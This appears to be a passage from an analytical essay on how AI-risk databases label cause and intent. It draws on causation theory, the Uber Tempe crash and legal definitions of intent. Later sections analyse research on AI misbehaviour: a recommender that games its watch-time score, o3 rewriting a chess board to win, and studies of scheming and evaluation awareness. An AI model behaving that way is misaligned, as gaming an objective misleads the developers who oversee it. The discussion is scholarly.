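The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause", the cause of a single event, that handles the huntsmen and the rocks (*Causes and Explanations*, 2005). *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) explains it with a forest fire. The modeller chooses variables, such as L for lightning, M for a match that an arsonist drops, and F for the fire, each with the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Equations describe how the variables depend on each other. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, F = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, F = min(L, M). The modeller leaves out factors taken for granted, such as oxygen in the air, or includes them as fixed background values, and under the definition they cannot be causes.

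To find out what would have happened without the match, the modeller sets M to 0, whatever led the arsonist to drop it, and recalculates everything that depends on it. A factor X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a way of setting the other variables, called a contingency, under which changing X would change the outcome. With X left as it was, the outcome must still occur under this contingency, even if some of the variables that link X to the outcome keep their actual values.
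3. X has no superfluous parts. (Dropping a match and sneezing is not a cause of the fire, because dropping the match is enough.)

If the contingency leaves everything as it was, the second condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is an actual cause. Other contingencies cover the harder cases. Each huntsman's shot is a cause because the death depends on it when the other huntsman does not fire. Suzy's throw, but not Billy's, is a cause, provided the model has variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Halpern compares these variables to evidence in court about which side of a body a bullet entered.

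The definition only establishes that X is a cause in a particular model. Halpern and Pearl note that X can be a cause in one model and not in another that differs only slightly. Halpern considers this an advantage, because people who disagree about a cause can then argue over which model represents the world better. He notes that smoking can't be a cause of lung cancer in a model that has no variable for smoking. The lists of causes in the last section limit what can be named as a cause in the same way, because a coder who can choose only "human", "AI" or "other" is working with a model that has no variable for the company.

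### A model of the Tempe crash

A simple model of the crash needs four variables:

- P = 1 if the perception software fails to recognise in time that someone is walking into the car's path
- B = 1 if Uber's settings suppress emergency braking
- O = 1 if the operator is not watching the road
- H = 1 if the pedestrian dies

Suppose that the death required all three failures together. The equation is then

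H = min(P, B, O).

On the night of the crash, all the variables were 1. Setting any one of P, B and O to 0 makes H equal 0, so each failure is a but-for cause. The three variables play the same role in the equation, so it gives no basis for naming the perception software, the operator or Uber's settings as *the* cause.

The model is a simplification. Its least certain part is the braking, because Volvo's simulations did not establish that its system would have prevented the crash. If braking would have come too late to save Herzberg, the right equation is H = min(P, O), and suppressing the braking did not cause her death. Engineers can investigate this with better simulations, but simulations cannot settle whether P or O was the main cause, because people can accept the same equation and still disagree about that.

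The model can also include Uber's safety management as a variable, S, which is 1 if management is poor. For simplicity, let P = S, B = S and O = S, so that a better-managed company would have fixed the software, left emergency braking on and made sure that its operators watched the road, which is roughly what Uber did after the crash. Setting S to 0 now prevents the death, so poor management is a but-for cause as well. The other three are still but-for causes, since setting O alone to 0, for example, still prevents the death. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The board nevertheless voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. That finding is consistent with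 Sumwalt's statement if the board was choosing among several genuine causes.

The but-for test breaks down if the facts are slightly different. Imagine that the software recognised Herzberg too late for any braking to help, and that Uber had disabled all automatic braking, so that recognising her earlier would not have helped either. With an inattentive operator, either of these failures is now enough:

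H = min(O, max(P, B)).

Correcting the perception software alone would not have saved Herzberg, because the car would not have braked. Restoring the brakes alone would not have saved her either, because the car would have braked too late. Neither failure is therefore a but-for cause of her death, but both are causes under Halpern and Pearl's definition.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) quantifies this difference. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1. In the second version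 of the crash, the death depends on P once B changes to 0. That is one change, so P has a degree of 1/2, as does B by the same reasoning.

| Factor | All three failures needed: but-for cause? | Degree of responsibility | Either technical failure enough: but-for cause? | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception failure (P) | Yes | 1 | No | 1/2 |
| Suppressed braking (B) | Yes | 1 | No | 1/2 |
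| Inattentive operator (O) | Yes | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Poor safety management (S) | Yes | 1 | Yes | 1 |

In the second version, poor management led to both technical failures, so it would pass the but-for test even if the operator would have looked away under any management. In Mackie's parallel example from cricket, an injured wicket-keeper cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either would have lost the team the match on its own, so neither passes the test, but the injury that led to both does. A coder who applies the test only to the failures nearest the harm can therefore miss a company that passes it.

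These degrees add up to 4 in the first version and 3 in the second, so they can't be read as the AI's and humans' shares of the harm. Halpern calls the measure naive and suggests alternatives, such as giving variables different weights. The definition of cause is also unsettled. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern compares three versions of the definition and says he knows of no way to show convincingly that any definition is the right one. His modified version lets the modeller hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Under this definition, P and B are a cause only in combination in the second version of the crash, so the perception failure is only part of a cause.

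Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected, given what the agent believed. In the first model, when the perception software fails at a crossing, the manager's decision to suppress emergency braking leads to a death only if the operator is looking away. If the manager believed that operators looked away 1% of the time (an invented figure), the manager's degree of blame is 0.01. Halpern notes that a court may care more about what someone should have known. If Uber's recordings would have shown operators looking down a third of the time, as the operator in Tempe did, the degree of blame rises to about 0.33. The decision's causal role is the same in both calculations, so a database that uses "caused" and "responsible" interchangeably merges quantities that can differ by a factor of 33.

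### How people pick out one cause

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that the real cause of an effect is the whole set of its conditions, and that we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them" alone. Bebb and Beebee describe the modern form of this view, egalitarianism, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*. It holds that everything an effect depends on is equally a cause of it. On this view, the flow of electricity to a laptop causes an email to go out just as much as the sender's click on "send" does. An egalitarian coder would give nearly every AI incident both the human and the AI label.

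In practice people are selective, and fairly predictably so. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré looked for the principles behind these choices. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, identifies two main ones in their book:

- **Abnormality:** people choose whatever departs from the normal course of events. They blame a house fire on a short circuit and not on oxygen, but they may well blame oxygen for a fire in a laboratory that normally excludes it.
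- **Choice:** people give a special place to free and deliberate acts that someone intends to bring about the result. If Anne carelessly spills petrol and Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, both cause the fire. If Bob throws the cigarette in maliciously, the law traces the fire to him and not to Anne.

The choice principle could explain why most fraud risks in the MIT Repository have the human label and most discrimination risks have the AI label. Fraud requires someone who intends to deceive, whereas descriptions of algorithmic discrimination rarely include anyone who wants to discriminate. But the grammar of the descriptions could also produce this pattern.

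Because nobody in the Tempe case intended the crash, only abnormality could single out a cause. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) describes an experiment that shows how strongly abnormality can influence people's judgements about causes. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the receptionist later has no pen to write down an important message. The problem depended equally on both of them, but on a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average agreement that the professor caused it was 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant.

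Hitchcock and Knobe explain this by the alternatives people consider. When something abnormal happens, people imagine something more normal in its place and check whether the outcome changes. They rarely imagine replacing a normal event with an abnormal one. "Normal" here combines what usually happens with what ought to happen. Another possible explanation is that participants blamed the professor and adjusted their causal judgement to match. The two explanations predict different judgements when someone breaks a rule and the result is good, because a norm has been broken but nobody is to blame for the outcome.

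Norms matter even more for omissions, such as the operator's failure to watch the road. Halpern imagines a patient in a hospital with 100 doctors, none of whom treats him. He would have recovered if any of them had, but only one doctor was assigned to him, and people name that doctor's failure as the cause. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) also uses norms to explain which omissions people select as causes. A bystander in Tempe who could have shouted a warning did not cause the crash in this ordinary sense, because it was not their job to watch for the car.

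### Changing the norm or the contrast

Which factor in the Tempe crash counts as abnormal depends on the norm. Uber's rules required the operator to watch the road, so by that norm her distraction was abnormal and the label is "human". But the NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Compared with how people usually behave when they monitor a reliable machine, it was not abnormal, and Uber's decision to leave one person alone in the car and rarely check on her was more unusual. A third possible norm is that a driving system should recognise people wherever they cross. The perception software fell short of that norm, so "AI" is a reasonable label.

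Halpern has a similar example with seat belts. If a belt is weaker than the legal standard and breaks in a crash, a court may call it a cause of the death. If the standard were lower and the same belt met it, the court might attribute the death to the force of the crash instead. Rules on how well a test vehicle must detect pedestrians could similarly change whether a perception failure is called a cause, even if the software stayed the same.

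What we call the cause also depends on what we compare the case with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argues that causation relates four things, not two, so a full causal claim has the form "c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*". Mackie had made a related point with the example of a man who develops skin cancer after exposure to radiation. The radiation is the cause if we compare the man's life before and after the exposure, but if we compare him with other men who received the same radiation, the cause must be something that distinguishes him from them, like his constitution.

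In the Tempe case, someone might ask why the car hit a pedestrian on this trip when it had driven the same road safely before. If the software and settings had not changed, the operator's phone use and Herzberg's crossing can explain the difference. Someone else might ask why this car hit her when a car with the same distracted operator but better perception software would not have. Here the software explains the difference, because the operator is the same in both cases. The first comparison supports the answer "human" and the second supports "AI", and both answers are true. The answer can also depend on which effect is being explained. Suppressed braking may explain why Herzberg died rather than surviving with injuries, even if it doesn't explain why the car hit her.

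### Does this make the label incoherent?

There is good support for the view that the cause people select depends on their norms and on what they want to know. These are facts about the people and not about the crash, but it doesn't follow that a label naming the AI as the cause has no coherent meaning. Similarly, which hospital is nearest depends on where someone is standing, but once the place is fixed, a map can show that an answer is wrong. Mackie called the question "What causes influenza?" incomplete until someone specifies whether it concerns people in general or only those already exposed to the virus. An entity label is incomplete in the same way until someone states its purpose.

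Hitchcock and Knobe argue that ordinary causal judgements are valuable because they tend to pick out suitable targets for intervention. A student who fails a test could have avoided the F if a lion had eaten the teacher or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the second thought is useful to her. If a taxonomy were used for that purpose, investigators could ask which single change by the developer would prevent the most crashes of this kind, and then test the answer. The change might be to the software, the braking rule or the supervision of operators. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton 1992) explains that Hart and Honoré also thought the line between causes and mere conditions was often a matter of fact rather than legal policy.

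Stating a purpose doesn't always produce one answer. If the purpose is only to find a change that would have prevented Herzberg's death, all four factors in the first model qualify, and a coder still needs a way to rank them, perhaps by cost. Norms also give the coder a lot of freedom. Halpern concedes that a modeller can make almost any causal claim false by choosing a suitable ordering of what is normal, but he responds that psychology and law limit the reasonable choices. Judges face the same difficulty when they appeal to common sense to decide which cause matters. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton, whom Summers quotes, calls this practice "an empty slogan". "Main cause" is open to the same criticism if the coding rules don't define it.

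A label chosen for one purpose can also mislead someone who uses it for another. Honoré distinguishes between using causes to predict, to explain and to attribute responsibility. Critics of his work with Hart object that criteria suited to explaining an event may not be suited to deciding who should pay for it, because applying them that way can turn a moment's carelessness into ruinous liability. The operator's phone use may best explain why this trip ended differently from others, but that does not establish how much of the responsibility is hers.

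Some of the rival taxonomies state a purpose. Shah and colleagues group risks by the mitigation that would help, and Critch and Russell sort them by who is accountable. Slattery and colleagues say the MIT Repository is meant to bring order to inconsistent terminology, which is a good reason to build a shared database but gives a coder no reason to name the perception software rather than the operator as the cause. They ask which entity a source presents as the main cause, so they adopt whatever purpose that source's author had, and the label is coherent as a record of what the author wrote.

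The Causal Taxonomy is incomplete as a claim about what causes harm, and people have completed it in different ways. MIT's business school describes it as classifying risks by their "root causes". In the Tempe model, the root cause is the company's safety management, which a coder could only record as "human" or "other". The Repository's website instead uses the wording "decision or action", which fits the perception failure.

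## Can an AI system act and intend in the sense the labels need?

Uber's software helped cause the Tempe crash by failing to recognise Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. But the entity label requires a "decision or action" by the AI, which seems to mean more than causing harm, since a short circuit can cause a fire without deciding anything. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several standards for what counts as acting, ranging from one so strict that the "AI" category would be empty to one so loose that a company would qualify as readily as a computer.

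### Action with and without a mind

The philosopher Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), sets a strict standard. She takes five conditions from theories of human action:

1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, including an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The mental states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect in the world.
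5. The effect helps or harms someone.

Johnson accepts that computers meet every condition except the one about mental states. A program's internal states cause what appears on a screen, and a signal from a computer can turn off a life-support machine. But she denies that computers have mental states, and argues that even if they did, they would not intend to act. Two people may have the same beliefs about someone and the same desire to stop her, yet only one picks up a gun and shoots. Johnson attributes the difference to human freedom.

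Johnson thinks that computers, unlike rocks, are not morally neutral. A landmine that kills a child years after a war explodes without anyone operating it, but its designers made it respond to pressure and soldiers chose where to bury it. Johnson attributes the killing to the designer, the artefact and the user acting together. She takes the same view of a program that spreads a worm across the internet and learns better ways of breaking into computers, because it learns as its designer programmed it to. If the MIT coders adopted her account, they would have to put nearly every AI risk under "other", which covers risks that involve both humans and AI.

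Johnson concludes that computer systems can never be moral agents, but her argument about freedom only gives a reason to doubt that they are free. She concedes that some may be non-deterministic, but replies that nobody can know whether their non-determinism resembles the human kind, which she calls mysterious. Moral agency is also a higher standard than a taxonomy needs, because a coder who chooses "AI" may only mean that the system did something, not that it deserves blame.

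Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, drop the requirement of a mind. They count a system as an agent if it has three properties:

- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a system has these properties depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to describe. Someone who watched Uber's test cars for a year might call the software adaptable because it drove differently after each update. An engineer studying a single trip would see fixed rules and attribute the updates to Uber. A coder applying the labels could defend either description, so the criteria are of little use until someone specifies the level.

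Floridi and Sanders also define moral agency without requiring free will, mental states or responsibility. They call an agent morally good if all its actions respect a chosen threshold, and evil if any action violates it. They accept that this greatly enlarges the class of moral agents, and they include animals and organisations among the candidates. By these criteria, Uber qualifies at least as clearly as its software. The critique *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* rejects the attempt to turn systems in general into moral agents by choosing a suitable level of abstraction.

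### Would the system have adapted?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance also does not require an agent to be free. On this view, something is an agent if people can usefully understand its behaviour as an attempt to achieve an objective. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to ask which move would help it win. But usefulness depends partly on the observer, and people readily see purposes where there are none.

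*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test that could be read as a more exact version of Dennett's idea. A system is an agent if it would have followed a different policy (a rule for choosing actions) had its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit passes, because it would charge different prices if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

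Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with a probability of only 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.3. When an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. This is evidence that the cheese was its reason for going right. The mouse must have a chance to learn, since it can't adapt to a change that it knows nothing about.

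Many machines cannot adapt in this way. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, an installed thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test. Kenton and colleagues apply similar reasoning to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from a numerical reward. The policy is frozen after training and only retraining would change it, so they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

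Uber's software would probably have failed in the same way. If a fault had made the brake command speed the car up, the software would have kept issuing the command until an engineer intervened. By this test, the agent in Tempe was the software together with Uber's process for developing it. That is close to Johnson's conclusion about designers and artefacts, although Kenton and colleagues reach it without any claim about freedom. Neither "human" nor "AI" describes this combined agent very well.

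Language models are harder to classify because they can adapt without retraining. If a frozen model reads in its instructions that a tool now deletes files instead of copying them, it may stop using the tool. To that extent, the model passes the test by itself.

### Causing harm and being responsible for it

Causing a death doesn't make a landmine an agent, and even an agent, such as a mouse, need not be responsible for anything. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) that the psychologist Bernard Weiner also distinguished causality, responsibility and blame. The entity label's phrase "decision or action" suggests that the entity did more than cause the harm, without implying that it deserves blame.

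When a machine behaves in ways its makers did not predict, people often confuse whether the makers are responsible with whether the machine is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Matthias's argument that a "responsibility gap" is growing: the less people can control complex computer systems, the less reasonable it is to hold people responsible for what the systems do. Even if Matthias is right, his argument doesn't show whether the machine is responsible instead. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Johnson would answer that designers who release programs they don't fully understand are taking a risk, and should be careful about what they release.

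The adaptation test is useful for a taxonomy because it excludes some cases. If the label required behaviour that responds to its consequences, coders could no longer use it for the electricity that data centres consume, because the models there don't adjust their behaviour to draw more or less power. They could still use it for an AI agent that deletes a file to free up disk space, as long as the agent wouldn't have deleted the file if doing so freed no space.

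### Whose goal, and whose expectation?

The Causal Taxonomy calls a risk intentional if it is an "expected outcome from pursuing a goal", but it doesn't specify who pursues the goal or who expects the outcome. In their methods, Slattery and colleagues refer to "an entity pursuing a goal", but they don't require this to be the entity the coder has named as the cause.

To illustrate an intentional risk, they describe an AI "intentionally programmed to act deceptively or to exhibit bias", but the intention there belongs to the programmer. The same supplement lists malicious design among the human actions that receive the "human" label, so they would presumably code this case as human and intentional. But a source document might warn only that AI systems will deceive their users. A coder could then choose "AI" and "intentional", and nobody reading the database could tell whether the system was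 pursuing its own end or doing what someone built it to do.

Their example of an unintentional risk, a system that inadvertently develops biases, has the same gap. Nothing in the example suggests that the system tried to avoid bias and failed. The people who trained the system are the ones who did not expect the bias.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) discusses a Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), that raised a practical version of this question. After a software error at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program made trades at about 250 times the going rate. The trades would be void if B2C2 had known that the traders on the other side were mistaken about the price. Because the program was deterministic, the judges asked what its programmer had known and intended when choosing the price months earlier. They found no proof of the necessary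 knowledge and let the trades stand. Ashton cites a commentator who thinks a program that learns its behaviour might call for different rules, with the law treating the programmer as a principal and the AI as the programmer's agent.

### Aims, side effects and long shots

Criminal lawyers distinguish two kinds of intent that the MIT definition merges. A person directly intends a result if it is the purpose of the act. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states base their criminal law, calls this acting "purposely". A person obliquely intends a result that is not the purpose but is a virtually certain side effect, which roughly corresponds to acting "knowingly" in the Code. In the standard example, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows that they almost certainly will if the bomb goes off.

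English courts can treat oblique intent as sufficient for murder, so there is legal precedent for calling the passengers' deaths intentional. They are also intentional under the MIT definition, because they are an expected outcome of pursuing the insurance money. But that definition covers outcomes that are less than virtually certain and acts that are not serious crimes. A company that trains a large model expects to use a lot of electricity, so the resulting emissions count as intentional, and the database gives them the same label as a fraud or a cyberattack.

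"Expected" can also exclude things that people intend. Ashton describes an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss. If he hits, he directly intended the killing, because otherwise anyone could attempt murder with impunity by choosing bad odds. A coder who takes "expected" to mean "likely" would have to call the killing unintentional. Similarly, someone who sends a million fraudulent emails doesn't expect any particular recipient to reply. The definition works for both cases only if "expected" means something like "foreseen as possible", but then almost every known risk of a product becomes intentional.

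Lawyers also count the steps needed to reach an aim as directly intended. Ashton cites an English case in which the court found that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official. This principle matters for AI systems that find unwelcome ways of reaching the objectives people give them.

### Three attempts at a definition for machines

Ashton translates the legal concepts into conditions that an algorithm could meet. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause it, and aims for it. The aim can be explicit, or implied if the agent had alternatives that it foresaw would be less likely to cause the result.

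The provision for implicit aims exists because courts can't observe a defendant's purposes and must infer them from choices. But it seems too broad. The bomber could have left the bomb at home, which would have made the passengers' deaths less likely, so by this provision he directly intended to kill them. That erases the distinction between direct and oblique intent, which Ashton wants to preserve. Ashton defines oblique intent separately, as intent that covers side effects the agent foresees as almost certain if its action or its plan succeeds. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds oblique intent to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition.

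Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention within the kind of causal model that Halpern and Pearl use for actual causes. An agent intends to bring about an outcome if it chose its policy partly to influence the relevant variable, the outcome is possible under that policy, and no other possible outcome would be better for the agent. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that the best outcome may be one that the agent can't affect. They imagine a video recommender whose only goal is watch time, which would be highest if the user fell asleep with the app running. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the recommender intends this outcome, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend the ordinary watching that it does bring about.

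Ward and colleagues start from the simpler idea that a person intends an outcome if guaranteeing it would remove their reason to act. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth. Her shoes may get wet too, but she would still water the plants if her shoes were certain to get wet, so she does not intend that outcome.

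The full definition allows for chance and for several reasons at once. A *setting* is one way in which all the chance factors might turn out, and EU is the agent's expected utility, or average score. An agent following policy π intentionally causes an outcome O in a setting e if there is a set Y of outcomes that includes O, and a group of settings for each outcome in Y, with e in the group for O, such that:

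1. For some alternative policy π′ that the agent could have followed, EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with Y fixed). "Fixed" means that in the chosen settings, the outcomes in Y take the values they would have had under π.
2. No smaller choice of outcomes or settings satisfies this inequality.

The inequality means that if these outcomes were going to happen anyway, the agent would lose nothing by switching to the other policy. Requiring the smallest choice excludes side effects, which would otherwise be counted among the agent's reasons. Ward and colleagues prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. They also prove that an outcome can be intentional only if it lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. The definition covers only direct intent, so under it the bomber doesn't intend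 to kill the passengers.

### A recommender that games its score

With a few additions, Ward and colleagues' recommender becomes a case of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective in a way that its developer did not want. Suppose the developer wants viewers to find programmes they like, and uses watching as a convenient measure. The recommender scores 1 if a viewer keeps watching and 0 otherwise. It has two policies:

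- **Follow its guess** about whether the viewer prefers comedy or drama. The guess is right 80% of the time, and viewers switch off when it is wrong, so EU = 0.8.
- **Show addictive clips**, which keep everyone watching by creating a craving for more, so EU = 1. The craving also costs viewers sleep, which does not affect the score.

Training leads the recommender to show the clips. To test whether it intends to keep people watching, suppose that the 20% of viewers whose tastes it would have guessed wrongly were certain to keep watching anyway. Following its guess would then score 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, the same as showing the clips. If fewer of these viewers were certain to keep watching, the score would be below 1, so the smallest-choice condition also holds. The recommender therefore intends to keep that 20% watching.

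The same calculation shows that the recommender intends the craving as a means, much as the man in the English case intended to corrupt the mayor. If those viewers were certain to develop the craving whatever the recommender showed them, they would keep watching, and following the guess would again score 1. The recommender does not intend the lost sleep, because following the guess would still score only 0.8 if every viewer were certain to lose sleep. It could obliquely intend the lost sleep in Ashton's sense only if it could foresee it, and a system that models only watching could not.

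The same definition gives a different result for the developer, who did not intend viewers to develop a craving. The developer released the recommender to match viewers with programmes, and would still have had that reason to release it if viewers were guaranteed to develop the craving anyway.

| Outcome | The recommender | A developer who did not foresee the craving | A developer who knew and released it anyway |
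|---|---|---|---|
| More watching | Intends it | Intends it as a measure of satisfaction | Intends it |
| Craving | Intends it as a means | Does not intend it | Intends it as a means, or obliquely as a known side effect |
| Lost sleep | Does not directly intend it | Does not intend it | Obliquely intends it if it is virtually certain |

A coder who reads that "the recommender made users compulsive viewers" could correctly label it intentional if they are thinking of the recommender, or unintentional if they are thinking of the developer. The entity label does not reliably settle which to choose. The MIT team describes AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, and notes that people may introduce such behaviour during design and development, for example through reward hacking. The coder could therefore also choose "human" and "unintentional" for the same sentence.

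The calculation assumes that the recommender's goal is the one its developer wrote down. This assumption can be wrong. In CoinRun, a simple video game, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and kept going to the end. Ward and colleagues infer that the agent did not intend to get the coin, even though it had been rewarded for getting it. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course to pick them up. So "the system's goal" can mean the goal in the developer's code or the goal the system learned, and a taxonomy that records intent would have to specify which.

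### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Nobody can read a utility function off a language model, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural version of their definition. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. If it does, the outcome was among its reasons for the original policy. They prove that the two definitions are equivalent for a system that always responds optimally to changes in its environment and departs from an alternative policy only when it gains by doing so.

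They tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user wrote about a possible heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit but stopped once the user had mentioned bananas. It gave more hints to a user who mentioned apples, so it was not just reacting to the mention of any fruit.

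A third test gave a less clear result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the method implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the new wording changed how it balanced being helpful against being harmless. In a conversation, the sentence that guarantees an outcome also gives the model new information, which makes these tests harder to interpret than tests that move a coin in a game.

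A more careful experiment could separate the explanations by having the user mention C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If the model still refused, the word itself would be the likely reason. Ward and colleagues present their GPT-4 tests as demonstrations, and they judged for themselves whether the meaning of a reply had changed. Measuring an intention would require rewording each prompt many times and counting how often the behaviour changed.

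### Should anyone say that a model intends something?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that researchers use mental language too freely when they study "scheming", an AI's covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people do not want it to have. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs made by his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him.

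Summerfield and colleagues object that researchers describe a modest ability in words that imply a richer one. *Language models often know when they are being evaluated* reports experiments in which models read transcripts and judged, better than chance, which ones came from tests. They compare this to an image classifier, which can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. The comparison is fair for that experiment, but it doesn't settle whether a model also behaves differently when it is being tested, which researchers would have to measure separately.

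Summerfield and colleagues also object when researchers ignore simpler explanations. In one set of experiments, language models played chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this counts as hacking. But the experimenters' definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the grounds that a model making one intentionally "may be trying to confuse the engine", although the model may just be playing badly. Ward and colleagues' method suggests that experimenters could tell the difference by guaranteeing the model a win and seeing whether the unexpected moves stop.

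Their most general argument is that a language model has no single identity to which intentions could belong. It can play many roles, like an actor who is convincing as a gangster on stage. The gangster's willingness to hurt rivals reveals little about what the actor wants or how the actor will behave after the show. For the same reason, they doubt that a model can "pretend" to accept its training, since pretending requires a real self to return to.

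The actor comparison is a good reason not to predict a model's ordinary behaviour from one dramatic scenario, but a weaker reason to avoid attributing intentions to the model within that scenario. An actor playing a poisoner puts no poison in the glass, whereas a model with access to a company's email can send real messages whatever role it is playing. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention also does not require a permanent self. GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" only because the researchers had given it that goal, and it would have had other intentions under other instructions.

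Ward and colleagues defend words like "believes" and "intends" against earlier warnings, provided the words have a testable meaning. They argue that a behavioural definition lets people use these familiar words precisely. Ashton adds that minds very unlike ours seem to act on purpose. New Caledonian crows make hooks to reach grubs, and swarming bees send out scouts and choose a new home by something like a vote. The law also ascribes intent to companies, although Ashton acknowledges the reply that companies consist of people with their own intentions.

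The two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Summerfield and colleagues allow that it may be reasonable to ascribe intentions on the basis of behaviour, and they don't claim that scheming is impossible. They want researchers to run control conditions and state an alternative explanation before ascribing intentions. Ward and colleagues' apple test is a small example of such a control. The two sides still dispute how much of the existing evidence meets that standard, and the answer varies from one experiment to the next.

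The MIT coders follow the wording of each source, so they do not have to take a side, but that wording can then decide both labels. One paper that Summerfield and colleagues criticise describes models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". A coder who follows the rule would label that risk "AI" and "intentional". Summerfield and colleagues would describe many such experiments as a model following one of two conflicting instructions from researchers. Given that description, the same coder might well choose "human" or "other".

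## How often do coders agree on the cause?

If two coders can defend different labels for the same event, the counts in a database depend on how often coders disagree. Nobody has measured this for the MIT Repository. Slattery and colleagues had one reviewer code each risk and discuss it with the team where that seemed relevant. They acknowledge that coding every risk twice would have reduced the chance of bias or error. They have not formally tested whether independent users can sort new risks reliably, and they recommend a study with coders from outside the team.

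Before choosing which documents to include, two reviewers independently screened the same 23 articles and agreed on 21 (91%). But deciding whether an article proposes a classification of AI risks is probably easier than deciding what causes a risk, so this figure is a poor guide to agreement on the entity labels. The coders also judged that 136 of the 1,725 risks gave too little information about entity, intent or timing to be labelled. A second coder might have excluded different risks, which could change the shares even if both coders agreed on every risk they both labelled.

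### The Incident Tracker's pilot study

There is slightly more evidence about incidents. A language model assigns the labels in the AI Incident Tracker. Mylius has it rate the severity of the harms in a separate step, using only structured information, because commentary in the reports had contributed to wrong severity ratings. The model is still given that commentary, where journalists are most likely to blame somebody, when it assigns the causal labels. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. He gives no equivalent figure for causes.

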